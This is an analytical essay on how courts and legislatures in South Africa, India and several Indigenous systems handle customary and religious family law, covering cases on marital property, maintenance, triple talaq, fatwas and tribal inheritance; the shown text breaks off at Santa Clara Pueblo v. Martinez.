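Elizabeth Gumede married under customary law in 1968. She ran the household and raised four children, and the family acquired two properties. Her husband sued for divorce in January 2003. The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act put couples who married after 15 November 2000 in community of property, with each spouse owning half of the joint estate, but left older marriages to customary law. Two codes set out that law in KwaZulu-Natal. According to GhostDigest's *Gumede* (2008), which reprints the Constitutional Court's explanatory note, the husband owned and controlled all family property under these codes, and the Natal code required the "inmates" of his homestead to obey him.

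The government argued that a divorce court could order a husband to transfer property to his wife. Deputy Chief Justice Moseneke, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that this did not help her while the marriage lasted. ESCR-Net's *Elizabeth Gumede vs President Republic South Africa and others* (2020) reports another reason from the judgment, that a wife who owned nothing did not enter the divorce court on an equal footing.

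The Court struck out the provisions in both codes and the part of the Recognition Act that preserved the old property rules. Its task was easier than in Bhe because the offending rule was written down. Nobody had to establish how Zulu couples really managed their money, and the Court could strike out the rule without condemning their actual practice. Mrs Gumede still needed a property rule, and the statute provided one, since community of property now covered older monogamous marriages too.

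The Gumede judgment did not cover marriages that had already ended in death or divorce, or marriages in which the husband had several wives. Women in older polygynous marriages waited nine more years, until the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Ramuhovhi decision* in 2017. The parties in that case agreed that wives had no ownership or control of marital property under Venda custom. The Court accepted this, though it noted that official and living custom differ in some respects. In Mayelane, four years earlier, the majority had refused to let one party's silence settle the content of Tsonga custom. Agreement between litigants is not much better than silence as evidence of how Venda families live. If the agreed account was wrong, the error did not harm the wives in Ramuhovhi. But an adviser who repeated it to a Venda woman as a description of her custom might talk her out of a claim that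 her own relatives would have honoured.

### VVC v JRM: one marriage, two weddings

By the 2020s the law already gave most wives in customary marriages half of the joint estate. The next dispute was about how easily a couple could sign that protection away. The agreed facts appear in the High Court of South Africa's *J.R.M v V.V.C and Others* (2024):

- On 5 August 2011 the couple married under customary law. They signed no contract about property, so they were in community of property.
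- On 19 February 2019 they signed what they called an antenuptial contract. It provided that their planned civil marriage would be out of community of property, with accrual.
- On 10 June 2021 they married again, this time under civil law, without dividing the joint estate.

Under an accrual system each spouse keeps a separate estate, and when the marriage ends the spouse whose estate has grown less receives half the difference in growth. In 2022 the husband, JRM, sued for divorce and asked the court to enforce the contract. His wife, VVC, replied that the contract was invalid. She argued that if it was valid, section 10(2) of the Recognition Act was unconstitutional because it let couples who added a civil marriage to a customary one change their property system without involving a judge. The High Court agreed with her on both points, and the case went to the Constitutional Court, which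 must confirm any finding that a statute is unconstitutional.

The Court gave judgment on 21 January 2026 and split six to three. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), Justice Majiedt reasoned for the majority as follows:

1. Only death or a divorce decree ends a customary marriage. The civil marriage did not end this one but absorbed it, so the couple had a single marriage that began in 2011.
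2. An antenuptial contract is a contract made before the marriage. For this couple that meant before August 2011.
3. Once a couple has married, they can change their property system only by applying to a court under section 21 of the Matrimonial Property Act, which the Recognition Act extends to monogamous customary marriages.
4. Section 10(2) therefore gives couples no way around the court. It only confirms that the marriage stays in community of property unless a valid contract from before the customary marriage provides otherwise.

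The 2019 contract was invalid, so VVC won the case. Her constitutional challenge failed because section 10(2) did not have the effect she complained of.

Justice Rogers, with two colleagues, thought the majority had misread the section. He took "marriage" to mean the civil marriage all three times it appears there, so a contract signed before the civil wedding was "antenuptial" in the ordinary sense. He objected that the majority's reading made section 10(2) redundant, because another section already settles whether the marriage is in community of property. He also defended the spouses' freedom to make their own contract. In his view, the majority had overridden what this couple agreed, and other couples would now have to pay for a court application. He did not think the majority's reading would do much for wives with less bargaining power, because their husbands could insist on a contract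 before the customary wedding or press them to join the application to court. He understood section 21 as a protection for creditors, not for wives.

The amount at stake depends on what happens to property from before the civil wedding. Suppose the couple had R800,000 in 2021, all in his name, and he saved another R200,000 before the divorce. In community of property, she receives half of the R1 million, or R500,000. If the contract had removed her share of the earlier property, she would receive only R100,000, half of the later growth. But Rogers held that the old joint estate survives if the contract does not deal with it. She would then keep R400,000 from before 2021 and gain R100,000 from the accrual, for the same total of R500,000. A wife could still lose her share of the old estate if the contract does deal with it and she signs without understanding it or being able to refuse.

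Rogers has the more natural reading of the words. The majority has the better case on protection, because a reluctant wife who goes before a judge at least meets someone who can ask questions. The wife in this case met nobody like that when she signed in 2019. This protection burdens couples in which both spouses want separate estates. There may be many such couples, since a family lawyer writes in the Mail & Guardian's *If customary law marriage comes first, no civil marriage allowed later* (2026) that having two weddings is popular in South Africa. However, press reports contradicted one another about what the Court had decided.

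The case also differs from Bhe because nobody asked the judges to condemn a customary rule. The majority protected the wife by holding that her customary wedding created a full marriage from the first day, and that a later civil ceremony could not reduce its status. However, the property system that came with the marriage was from Parliament rather than from her community.

### The family house

Equal shares and registered ownership can also take a home away from people whom custom would protect. Families in South African townships often treat a house as belonging to all of them, including relatives who have moved away and may need to come back. The deeds registry has no category for this (Dickinson, 2026, *Draft deeds bill fails to address the township family house crisis*), so the house has to be registered in someone's name.

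If the family house is registered in the eldest brother's name, nothing changes while he honours the family's understanding about who may live there. His divorced sister, who grew up in the house, has a place there by custom, but in law she may be an occupier with no title. If he sells the house, or dies and his wife and children inherit it under the statute, the new owners may be able to ask her to leave.

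Dickinson quotes Judge du Plessis, who in the Shomang case of 2022 called the ownership model "an inflexible system that does not allow for alternative models of holding land". Dickinson himself describes conflicts over family houses as an epidemic. He works on land and housing at Lawyers for Human Rights, so he sees the families who have fallen out, and "epidemic" is his description rather than a count. But the mechanism is the one Ngcobo described in 2004, and the South African Law Reform Commission had seen it too. Ngcobo cited the Commission's advice that the law should preserve family property, because many such houses are a family's only home and livelihood. The Commission also advised that a magistrate should hold an inquiry before deciding who gets a house, and consider the best interests of the family and the equality of spouses.

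An inquiry of that kind takes longer than applying a fixed rule, and the brother may have more influence over it than his sister. Still, these disputes make it hard to say that statute protects women and custom harms them, because a widow may need the statute to stay in the same house where her sister-in-law may need the custom.

### What changed outside the courts

Some widows were already keeping their husbands' land before Bhe, so the ruling does not explain every case in which a widow does so. The majority in Bhe cited the Law Reform Commission's finding that widows often took over land and other assets, especially when they had young children, and that in some families the youngest son had replaced the eldest as heir. Likhapha Mbatha, a researcher who gave evidence, said that people in some places no longer observed the formal rules. Magistrates still applied them. The ruling may therefore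 have brought officials closer to what some families already did, while other families carried on as before.

The direct effect of Bhe was to move new estates from the old racial procedure to the Master of the High Court, who supervises the estates of the dead, and to officials acting for the Master. This helps a widow whose family reports the death and the property. It helps much less when a widow's brothers-in-law start ploughing her field, unless she can reach an official and withstand the dispute that follows. A widow who, like Mayelane, never registered her marriage may first have to prove that she was married.

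Legislative reform was also slow. ESCR-Net reports that a bill to amend the Recognition Act to reflect the Gumede and Ramuhovhi judgments was still before Parliament's second house in December 2020, twelve years after Gumede. By 2024 the High Court was quoting a version of the Act without the words that had excluded older marriages. Couples did not follow the statute closely either. VVC and her husband signed their contract more than eighteen years after the Act came into force, and even lawyers disagreed about whether it was valid until the judges ruled. The Pretoria Attorneys Association, which joined the High Court case as a friend of the court, argued that it was a proper antenuptial contract.

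These are signs of a gap between judgments and practice, but they do not show how large it is. Litigants are unusual because they found a lawyer and their families could not settle. Measuring the effect on widows would mean asking households in the same villages who holds the land, both before and after a ruling, and comparing them with households in places where custom had already changed. Registration figures alone could mislead, because registrations might rise when offices become easier to access, and a widow can hold a certificate and still lose the field.

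### May a person refuse a traditional court?

Many disputes over land and family go to a chief's court before they go to a magistrate. South Africa has spent years working on a law to regulate these courts, and the longest argument has been over whether someone summoned to one may refuse and take the dispute elsewhere.

The 2017 version of the Traditional Courts Bill contained an opt-out clause. Legalbrief's *Traditional Courts Bill process limps on* reports that a National Assembly committee removed it, pointing out that a dissatisfied person could appeal to a magistrate after exhausting the traditional hierarchy. A legal adviser had warned that the Bill would be unconstitutional without the clause, the Mail & Guardian reported. Parliament's second house passed the Bill on 2 December 2020, still without the clause, according to Daily Maverick's *Activists implore President Ramaphosa not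 to sign controversial Traditional Courts Bill* (2020). Seven provinces voted for it, and the Western Cape and KwaZulu-Natal voted against it.

Sonke Gender Justice, a campaign group, argued that compulsion goes against custom, because customary justice depends on consent. It also objected that the courts' boundaries still followed those of the Bantustans, the territories that apartheid governments set aside for Africans. Some people would therefore be subject to a chief's authority because of where officials had drawn those boundaries.

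In a speech recorded by People's Assembly, a speaker defending the Bill in Parliament replied that the constitution already makes practising one's culture voluntary. The Bill also required traditional courts to watch for discrimination, including on grounds of gender and marital status. But that general freedom is of little use to a widow who has received a summons and does not know whether she may ignore it. She can appeal only after she has lost, perhaps several times, in front of people she will go on living among.

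Supporters of opting out less often mention that if a widow may leave the chief's court, so may her in-laws. She may want a cheap hearing in her own language, before neighbours who saw her work the land, but richer relatives could insist on a magistrate two hours away. A rule that let only the more vulnerable party opt out would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide who that was before the case began.

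The Bill is now the Traditional Courts Act 9 of 2022. LawLibrary's *Traditional Courts Act, 2022* (2023) dates the President's assent to 16 September 2023 and lists the Act as not yet in force. SAnews' *Have your say on Traditional Courts Regulations, Draft Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, in December 2025, the justice department said the Act would take effect once the Minister had issued regulations. The department published drafts and took comments until 13 February 2026, according to Acts Online's *Traditional Courts Act* (2025). Until the Act takes effect, traditional courts continue under older rules that vary by province and custom, so a widow who asks whether she has to attend needs an answer based on the rules in her own province, not on the new Act.

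## What does India's system of separate family laws show?

Unlike South Africa, which put customary law under its Bill of Rights, India kept separate family laws for its religious communities after independence and left open how far the constitution's guarantee of equality applied to them. Two women on the same street can inherit different shares of their fathers' property because their families have different religions.

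### Which law applies to whom

An Indian's religion normally decides which family law applies. Hindu law also covers Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, and Parliament codified most of it in 1955 and 1956. For Muslims, a 1937 Act requires courts to apply Muslim personal law but does not list its rules, so judges look for them in earlier judgments, religious texts and colonial digests. Christians and Parsis have their own statutes. Couples of any religion can instead marry under a civil law, the Special Marriage Act of 1954.

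Tribal status can override religion in deciding which family law applies. The constitution provides for an official list of Scheduled Tribes. The main Hindu family statutes do not apply to members of these tribes, even those who consider themselves Hindu. They mostly follow their own tribe's customs.

Suppose a father dies without a will, leaving Rs 1,200,000, a son, a daughter and no other close relatives:

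| Family | Son receives | Daughter receives | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist or Jain | Rs 600,000 | Rs 600,000 | Hindu Succession Act, 1956 |
| Muslim | Rs 800,000 | Rs 400,000 | Muslim personal law |
| Christian | Rs 600,000 | Rs 600,000 | Indian Succession Act, 1925 |
| Scheduled Tribe | Depends on custom | Depends on custom | The tribe's practice, which someone may have to prove |

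An AI adviser that does not ask about religion and tribe has to guess them. If it assumes what is true of most Indians, it will apply the Hindu statute to tribal women whom that statute excludes.

Article 44 of the constitution directs the state to "endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code, meaning one family law for all citizens. But it is a directive principle, meant to guide governments, and no court can enforce it. Courts can enforce the fundamental rights, including equality before the law under Article 14. In 1951, however, the Bombay High Court held in Narasu Appa Mali that these rights do not apply to personal law unless a legislature has enacted it, and the Supreme Court has never squarely settled whether that is correct. Indian judges have therefore often looked for ways to help a wife or daughter without declaring her community's law unconstitutional.

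### Maintenance after Shah Bano

In the 1970s a lawyer in Indore put his wife, Shah Bano, out of the house after more than forty years of marriage. She asked a magistrate for maintenance under section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The section allows a magistrate to order a man with sufficient means to support a wife who cannot support herself, and it counts a divorced woman as a wife until she remarries. Her husband divorced her while the case was pending. He argued that Muslim law required him to support her only during iddat, the waiting period of roughly three months after a divorce.

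Five judges unanimously rejected this in 1985, as the Supreme Court of India's *Mohd. Abdul Samad versus The State of Telangana & Anr* (2024) recounts. They held that section 125 was available to a divorced wife whatever her personal law provided. They also offered their own reading of the Quran and regretted that governments had done so little about Article 44. Many Muslim organisations took the judgment as an attack on their religion. Shah Bano then put her name to an open letter rejecting it. It is hard to know how freely she did so, since she lived among people protesting against her victory.

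Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986. Section 3 entitled a divorced woman to "a reasonable and fair provision and maintenance", which her former husband had to pay within the iddat period. If she could not support herself afterwards, she had to turn to her relatives, and then to the Wakf Board, which administers Muslim charitable endowments. The Act seemed to take away what Shah Bano had won.

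Her own lawyer, Danial Latifi, was among those who challenged it. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by reading it generously. It treated "within" the iddat period as a deadline for the payment, and held that a "fair provision" had to be large enough to cover a divorced woman's needs after that period too. The judges added that if the Act limited her to three months' support, it would not be a reasonable substitute for section 125. But they did not decide whether she could still use section 125 itself, and High Courts later disagreed about it.

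Mohd Abdul Samad's case settled the point. His wife left him in April 2016 and later brought a criminal complaint against him. He divorced her in September 2017. He said he tried to send her Rs 15,000 for the iddat period and she refused it. A family court awarded her Rs 20,000 a month under section 125 while the case continued, and the High Court reduced this to Rs 10,000. He argued that the 1986 Act was a special law for Muslims and displaced section 125, the general law.

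The two judges disagreed with him in separate opinions. A woman who has married and divorced under Muslim law may use section 125, the 1986 Act, or both, and a magistrate can adjust one payment to account for the other. Justice Nagarathna noted that a woman who applied under the 1986 Act could switch to the general rules only if her former husband agreed. She does not need his agreement to go directly to a magistrate under section 125.

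This right of exit belongs to only one side. In the South African debate over traditional courts, the difficulty with such a right was deciding in advance which party was more vulnerable. In India, the legislature had already decided this by limiting section 125 to people who cannot support themselves.

It took 39 years to get from Shah Bano to this answer, and the text of the 1986 Act is still a poor guide to it. Someone who read only that Act would probably tell a divorced Muslim woman that her former husband owes her about three months' support. The 2024 judgment also needs updating, because India has replaced the whole Code of Criminal Procedure. The old code still governs cases filed before 1 July 2024, according to Scroll's *Divorced Muslim women can claim maintenance under CrPC, rules Supreme Court*, but a woman who applies now has to rely on the equivalent section of the new code.

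### Instant triple talaq

Samad divorced his wife by triple talaq, in which a husband pronounces the divorce three times at once to end the marriage immediately. The Supreme Court had set the practice aside a month earlier in Shayara Bano (2017). Shayara Bano's husband had divorced her this way by letter after some fifteen years of marriage.

The five judges split three to two against triple talaq, and the majority gave two different reasons. Justices Nariman and Lalit held that the 1937 Act had turned triple talaq into statutory law, so the constitution applied to it. The practice let a husband end a marriage on a whim with no attempt at reconciliation, which they found manifestly arbitrary and so contrary to Article 14. Justice Joseph thought that the 1937 Act did not regulate divorce. He voted against triple talaq because he found it contrary to the Quran and therefore never valid Muslim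 law.

Chief Justice Khehar and Justice Nazeer dissented. They regarded the practice as part of the faith of most Sunni Muslims in India, and therefore protected by the Constitution. They would have suspended it for six months and left Parliament to legislate.

Justice Joseph agreed with the dissenters that the 1937 Act had not made triple talaq statutory. He therefore joined one majority of three in ending the practice and another in rejecting the constitutional route to ending it. Like Justice Zondo in Mayelane, he relied on the community's own law, which let him rule for the wife without calling that law unequal. But this required a secular court to decide a religious question on which scholars disagree. Many jurists of the Hanafi school, which most Indian Muslims follow, hold that a man who pronounces triple talaq commits a sin but that the divorce still takes effect.

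In 2019 Parliament made instant divorce by triple talaq a crime, with up to three years in prison for the husband. The statute also entitles the wife to a subsistence allowance. Religious bodies such as the All India Muslim Personal Law Board objected that Parliament was interfering in their law and treating Muslim men as criminals, when a Hindu man who abandons his wife commits no comparable offence.

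Some Muslim women's groups objected too. The Bebaak Collective had supported the court challenge to triple talaq but opposed prison sentences, because a husband in jail cannot earn money to pay an allowance, and a wife who depends on him may not dare to report him. It is also not obvious what harm deserves three years in prison if the words have no legal effect and the couple are still married. The Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan had campaigned for a law and welcomed it. Samad's case gives this group's position some support, because a husband pronounced the formula and obtained a certificate of divorce weeks after the highest court had declared the formula invalid. But a single case cannot show whether prison deters other husbands or mostly deters wives from complaining.

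### Religious opinions and who asks for them

A religious opinion can harm a couple who never asked for it. Imrana, a 28-year-old mother of five, said that her father-in-law had raped her. In response to a journalist's question, the seminary Dar-ul-Uloom Deoband issued a fatwa, an expert's opinion on Islamic law, which held that the rape, if proved, made her permanently unlawful to her husband. Neither Imrana nor her husband had approached the seminary.

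Vishwa Lochan Madan brought the case, asking the courts to disband the dar-ul-qazas, bodies in which a qazi, or Islamic judge, hears family disputes. He called them a parallel judicial system. The central government replied that they mediated disputes cheaply and had no powers of enforcement, and that a few bad examples did not justify abolishing them. Deoband accepted that it could not enforce its opinions, but said that God-fearing Muslims obey them.

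In the Supreme Court of India's *Vishwa Lochan Madan versus Union of India & Ors* (2014), two judges refused to disband the bodies but set limits on what they may do:

1. A fatwa is an opinion. It binds nobody, including the person who asked for it.
2. Anyone may ignore it, and nobody has to go to court to have it set aside.
3. Anyone who tries to enforce it by coercion acts illegally.
4. Scholars may go on giving opinions, and people may go on asking for them and following them.
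5. No body may issue an opinion on an individual's rights, status or obligations unless that individual has asked. If the person is incapacitated, someone who cares about their welfare may ask for them.

Some newspapers reported the Indian Supreme Court's ruling on fatwas as a triumph for Muslims, and others as a deliverance from fatwas. Mahmood (2014), in *Indian Supreme Court Has Not Declared Fatwas Illegal*, thought both versions wrong. He argued that as long as the law allows private bodies to settle disputes, a court cannot order the abolition of only one community's bodies.

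The fifth limit is unusual because it depends on who asks for the opinion. Although a fatwa has no legal force, the judges thought it mattered who requested one, because a fatwa draws its strength from religion and can have a serious psychological effect on a believer who wants to disregard it. Imrana was legally free to ignore what Deoband had written, but her neighbours could read it too. The judges accepted opinions given to strangers on matters that concern the whole community, but were troubled that a stranger could obtain a ruling on one woman's marriage.

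The judgment is less clear about people who are neither strangers nor the person concerned. In their reasoning, the judges would allow a question from someone with a "direct interest in the matter", but their final order mentions only the individual whose rights are at stake. Alice's in-laws in Kitgum want the land for themselves, so they could ask for an opinion on whether she had lost her claim to it under the reasoning, but not under the order. The order protects her better, but her in-laws also need to know what their rights are, and an opinion on the land will affect both sides.

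An AI adviser usually knows even less than Deoband did about who is asking. The 2014 judgment was not about AI, and a chatbot does not have a seminary's standing, but a brother-in-law can still show a widow an AI's answer as if it were a ruling. An adviser can apply the judgment's distinction by explaining to anyone what Hanafi scholars teach about a subject, while being much more reluctant to pronounce on the marriage of a particular woman who has not asked.

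### Councils that punish

The Supreme Court was far less tolerant of khap panchayats, unelected councils of clan or caste elders in northern India. Some had ordered couples who married outside their caste or within their clan to separate, or had ordered their families to cast them out. Relatives had killed couples for such marriages. The organisation Shakti Vahini asked the Court to act. The councils replied that they condemned killings and only discouraged marriages within the clan, some of which, they argued, Hindu marriage law already prohibits.

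In Shakti Vahini (2018), three judges held that two adults who want to marry need no consent from family, clan or community. A court can rule that a marriage breaks the law, but a council has no authority to enforce that law itself. The judges also ruled that any assembly that tries to prevent or break up such a marriage is illegal. They told the police to warn councils that planned to meet for this purpose, record meetings that went ahead, and prosecute those responsible. They told state governments to provide safe houses for threatened couples.

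The two kinds of body fared so differently because the dar-ul-qazas gave advice and the councils punished people, not because of religion. A dar-ul-qaza lost no legal standing when people ignored its opinions, and the government described it as a place people went to settle disputes. The councils imposed penalties on couples who had never accepted their authority. But advice and punishment are harder to tell apart in a village than in a court judgment. If elders tell a family that it has disgraced the clan, and nobody will then employ the family or marry its children, the elders may never have issued an order that the police could record.

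### When nobody can prove the custom

Dhaiya, the only daughter among six children, belonged to the Gonds, a Scheduled Tribe of central India. In October 1992 her relatives refused her children a share of her father's land, and her children went to court. They first argued that the Hindu Succession Act should apply because their family had adopted Hindu ways. This argument failed because they had no evidence that the family had done so, and section 2(2) of the Act excludes Scheduled Tribes unless the central government decides otherwise.

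The trial court then asked whether Gond custom allowed daughters to inherit. Three witnesses said that it did, but none could name a woman who had received land, so the court dismissed the claim. It was reasonable to ask for examples. Bennett criticised a South African court for finding a rule of custom in the conduct of one family, and these witnesses could not cite even one family. But the court never asked the male relatives for examples of daughters whom custom had excluded.

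The Supreme Court of India reversed the decision for that reason in *Ram Charan & Ors. versus Sukhram & Ors* (2025). Justice Karol found that the lower courts had assumed a custom of excluding women from inheritance and left Dhaiya's heirs to disprove it. They could as easily have assumed that daughters inherit and asked the defendants to prove otherwise. He called their starting point a "patriarchal predisposition" taken from Hindu law, which did not apply to the family.

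Neither side had proved a custom, so no rule governed the inheritance. Justice Karol therefore applied an 1875 statute that required courts in the region to act according to "justice, equity and good conscience" where no other law applied. Parliament had repealed the statute in 2018, but the repeal did not affect existing rights, and Dhaiya's right dated from her father's death, roughly thirty years before the lawsuit. British officials had used almost the same phrase to reject customs they disliked, but here it helped a tribal woman's heirs against relatives who claimed that custom supported them. Justice Karol added that denying her a share when custom did not address the question would violate her equality with her brothers. Her heirs won an equal share nearly 33 years after the refusal.

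The ruling helps daughters most where evidence of the custom is poor. It does not settle what happens when a tribe can prove that only sons inherit. Justice Karol did not have to decide such a case, though his remark that customs "cannot remain stuck in time" suggests how he might approach one. South Africa's Constitutional Court faced that question in Bhe and replaced the customary rule.

The Supreme Court has also been unwilling to extend the Hindu Succession Act to tribal women. In Kamla Neti (2022) it rejected a tribal daughter's claim under the Act, though it urged the government to consider changing the law. In October 2025, in Nawang v Bahadur, it set aside a High Court direction that daughters in the tribal areas of Himachal Pradesh should inherit under the Act. A tribal daughter therefore has no statutory share. But her brothers can no longer expect to win merely because she cannot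 prove a custom in her favour, and an adviser who tells her only that "tribal custom applies" omits this point, which is the one most likely to help her.

### The state codes

Parliament has never enacted the code that Article 44 describes, but state legislatures have begun to. The table shows the position in the latest reports, from October 2026. It relies mainly on The Sentinel's *Uniform Civil Code* (2026). The date of Uttarakhand's vote comes from News On AIR (2026), the date of Assam's from The Sentinel's *Assam Forms Panel to Draft UCC Rules Ahead of 2026 Rollout* (2026), and the details for Gujarat from The Hitavada's *President’s nod to Guj UCC* (2026).

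| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Goa | A Portuguese civil code of 1867 remains in force |
| Uttarakhand | Passed in February 2024; in force since January 2025 |
| Gujarat | Passed on 24 March 2026; President's assent on 17 September; the state has yet to fix a starting date |
| Assam | Passed on 27 May 2026; President's assent on 29 September; a committee is drafting the rules |
| Madhya Pradesh | Passed in July 2026 |
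| Maharashtra and Rajasthan | Expert panels are drafting |

Sehgal (2026) reports in *The Central Government Is Set To Implement The Uniform Civil Code* that a bill is already before Rajasthan's legislature. Home Minister Amit Shah wants uniform civil codes by 2029 in all 21 states that the governing coalition runs.

The new codes ban polygamy, require couples to register marriages, and give daughters the same inheritance rights as sons. In the example above, the Muslim daughter's share would rise from Rs 400,000 to Rs 600,000. Religious weddings can continue. In Gujarat, a couple may still marry by the Muslim nikah or the Hindu saptapadi, but the marriage must also meet the statute's conditions (Kshatriya, 2026, *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu’s assent*). The codes also regulate unmarried couples. In Gujarat, partners who live together must submit a joint statement to a registrar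 and report any separation.

Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam all exempt Scheduled Tribes. Gujarat also exempts groups whose customary rights are protected under Part XXI of the constitution. Hindustan Times' *BJP's state-by-state push for UCC raises a key question* (2026) asks what "uniform" means when each state can write its own rules and leave out tribal communities. A Muslim daughter in Uttarakhand now has an equal share by statute, but a tribal daughter there must still depend on custom and, if her brothers resist, on the reasoning in Ram Charan. There are good reasons for a state legislature not to impose its family law on tribes it did not consult, but the exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that these codes exist to give all women equal rights.

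For some years, an adviser will also need to ask about dates. The daughter of a Muslim man in Dehradun inherits under Muslim personal law if he died in December 2024, but under the Uttarakhand code if he died in March 2025.

### Would one code be fairer?

Supporters of a uniform code argue that a woman's rights should not depend on her parents' religion. The earliest supporters included the feminists Hansa Mehta and Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, who were helping to draft the constitution. In 1947 they and a colleague, Minoo Masani, dissented because they wanted a right to a uniform code that courts could enforce. They thought separate personal laws kept the nation divided. The record since then gives them some support. Courts eventually fixed the law on maintenance for divorced Muslim women, but they have not changed the rule that a Muslim daughter inherits half of a son's share, which a legislature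 can change with a single Act.

Many women's groups favoured a uniform code into the 1980s but grew wary after the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party made it a leading demand. The feminist lawyer Flavia Agnes has argued that such a code would probably treat Hindu law as the norm, present Muslim women as victims in need of rescue, and overlook what they can already win in court. The Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan instead drafted a reformed Muslim family law that provides equality for women. Minority organisations and opposition parties want wider consultation first. Kamdar (2026), in *UCC મુદ્દે NDAમાં મતભેદ!*, reports that the Janata Dal (United), a party in the governing coalition, does too.

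Uniformity and equality are different things, though both sides sometimes treat them as the same. India's separate inheritance law for Christians gives sons and daughters equal shares. Gujarat's code, which applies to almost everyone, sets a higher minimum age of marriage for men (21) than for women (18). If equality is the aim, Parliament could require it of every personal law and leave the rest of each community's rules in place. A single code would still have an advantage for couples from different religions, who would otherwise have to work out whose law applied.

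Feminists who oppose the new codes also object to the registration of unmarried couples. In Uttarakhand, the registrar informs the parents if either partner is under 21. A young woman living with a man from another caste or religion may be hiding from her parents, and the state could tell them where she is, even though it is required under Shakti Vahini to provide her with a safe house.

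## What do Indigenous courts show about who should decide?

In South Africa and India, state judges had the last word on what a community's law required, even when they consulted its members. Indigenous courts offer other ways to divide that authority, but they vary widely in how much power they give Indigenous people.

| Arrangement | Whose law it applies | Who interprets that law | When an outside court can intervene |
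|---|---|---|---|
| State court with elders (circle sentencing, Koori, Nunga and Rangatahi Courts) | The state's | A state judge, after listening to the elders | On an ordinary appeal |
| A nation's own court or council (Navajo Nation, Santa Clara Pueblo) | The nation's | Its judges, peacemakers or council | Rarely, and mainly when the nation detains someone |
| Indigenous authority under a constitution (Colombia, Canada) | The nation's | The nation's authorities | When they cross a constitutional limit |

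New Zealand has also gone in another direction, by drawing on Māori custom in the law that applies to everyone.

### Elders in a state court

In 2002, New South Wales introduced circle sentencing, in which Aboriginal elders help a magistrate sentence Aboriginal adults who have been found guilty. According to *Circle Sentencing, incarceration and recidivism* (Yeong and Moore, 2020), the magistrate refers an offender, who must agree to take part, and a local Aboriginal Community Justice Group decides whether the case is suitable. The group considers the offender's ties to the community, how the offence affected the community, and who would benefit from a circle. The scheme excludes sexual offences and the most serious assaults.

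Four elders, usually two men and two women, then sit in a circle with the magistrate, the police prosecutor, the offender and a defence lawyer. The victim can attend with a support person. They discuss the offender's life, the harm to the victim, how similar crimes have affected the community, and what might prevent another offence. They work out a sentence together, usually by majority, but the magistrate has the final say.

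Victoria's Koori Courts and South Australia's Nunga Courts follow a similar model. In New Zealand's Rangatahi Courts, a Youth Court judge sits on a marae, a Māori community's meeting ground. Young people introduce themselves by naming their ancestors, mountain and river, and elders talk to them about where they belong. The judge then checks their progress on a plan they have already agreed on with their families, the police and the victim.

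All of these courts apply state law. Elders may know whether an apology will satisfy the victim's family, or which uncle a young man listens to, but the court does not ask them to decide the case by Aboriginal or Māori law. In New South Wales the state also helps decide who speaks for the community. A minister appoints the Community Justice Group on the recommendation of a government employee, and the magistrate must approve everyone in the circle.

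### Does circle sentencing work?

Yeong and Moore compared 656 court appearances that ended in a circle with about 92,000 in which a magistrate sentenced an Aboriginal offender in the usual way. The cases ran from March 2005 to August 2018, and the comparison group came from courts that did not offer circles at the time. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, criminal record, plea, seriousness of the offence and other differences.

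| Outcome | Circle | Ordinary sentencing | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to prison | 6.3% | 18.0% | 9.3 percentage points lower |
| Reoffended within 12 months, if not sent to prison | 35.0% | 40.5% | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Average time to the next offence, among those who reoffended | 659 days | 534 days | 55 to 63 days longer, depending on the adjustment |

Imprisonment falls to about half the ordinary rate, but the circle chooses the sentence, so this figure mostly reflects what circles decide. The reoffending figures better measure what happens to offenders afterwards, though they are weaker.

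The main problem is selection. The process filtered out people with poor prospects, which would make circles look successful even if they changed nobody's behaviour. Magistrates referred 972 people, but 242 never went through a circle because the group found them unsuitable, they refused, or the circle was cancelled, in some cases after a new offence. The researchers could trace 149 of these 242 people to a sentence. Of those 149, about 25% went to prison, and 47% of the rest reoffended within a year. Both rates are higher than for ordinary sentencing as a whole.

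Other differences biased the comparison against the circles. Circle participants were younger, and 48% had committed a violent offence, compared with 28% of the others. Yeong and Moore could not tell whether the overall bias favoured the circles or counted against them, and they warn against treating their estimates as the effect of the circles.

The prison result held up in all ten alternative analyses, with a gap between 7 and 11 points. The reoffending result was statistically significant in only four. It also lost significance when they compared people who had received the same type of penalty, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the penalties that circles choose. Circle participants were slightly more likely to commit a violent offence next, but no more likely to commit one of the serious violent crimes that victims usually report. A 2008 evaluation had found no difference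 in reoffending.

On this evidence, elders and magistrates together send fewer people to prison without any clear rise in reoffending overall. That is a good reason to continue the circles and to run the randomised trial that Yeong and Moore recommend. But the circles were not interpreting custom, so the evidence doesn't show who interprets it best.

### Navajo peacemaking

The Navajo Nation in the south-western United States has its own trial courts and supreme court, which apply Navajo statutes and what they call Navajo common law. In 1982 its judges set up a peacemaking forum based on an older practice. Peacemakers are people the community respects for their wisdom and good judgment, and they may already know the family involved.

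A Navajo peacemaking session usually begins with a prayer. The person with the complaint speaks, then the other party, and relatives may join in. The peacemaker draws on Navajo stories and teachings relevant to the problem, and challenges people who make excuses. The group then looks for an agreement that will restore *hózhó*, a state of harmony or balance. The agreement may include *nályééh*, a payment or other act that makes up for the harm. The parties can ask a Navajo court to turn the agreement into an enforceable judgment.

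Robert Yazzie, a former Navajo chief justice, called this horizontal justice, in contrast to a vertical system in which a judge imposes a decision. A horizontal process gives relatives more power, which they may misuse. The legal scholar Donna Coker, who studied peacemaking in domestic violence cases in the 1990s, found that it could bring a woman practical help and lead a violent man's family to reject his excuses. She also warned that women might feel forced to take part, and that an apology might let the man off too easily.

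Navajo judges, like South African ones, sometimes have to find out what a custom is, and may hear experts when the parties disagree about it. But a Navajo court's ruling is a Navajo institution's account of Navajo law, and other Navajo institutions can correct it.

### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe of about 1,350 people in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier, the Pueblo's council had passed an ordinance that gave membership to the children of men who married outside the Pueblo but denied it to the children and husbands of women who did.

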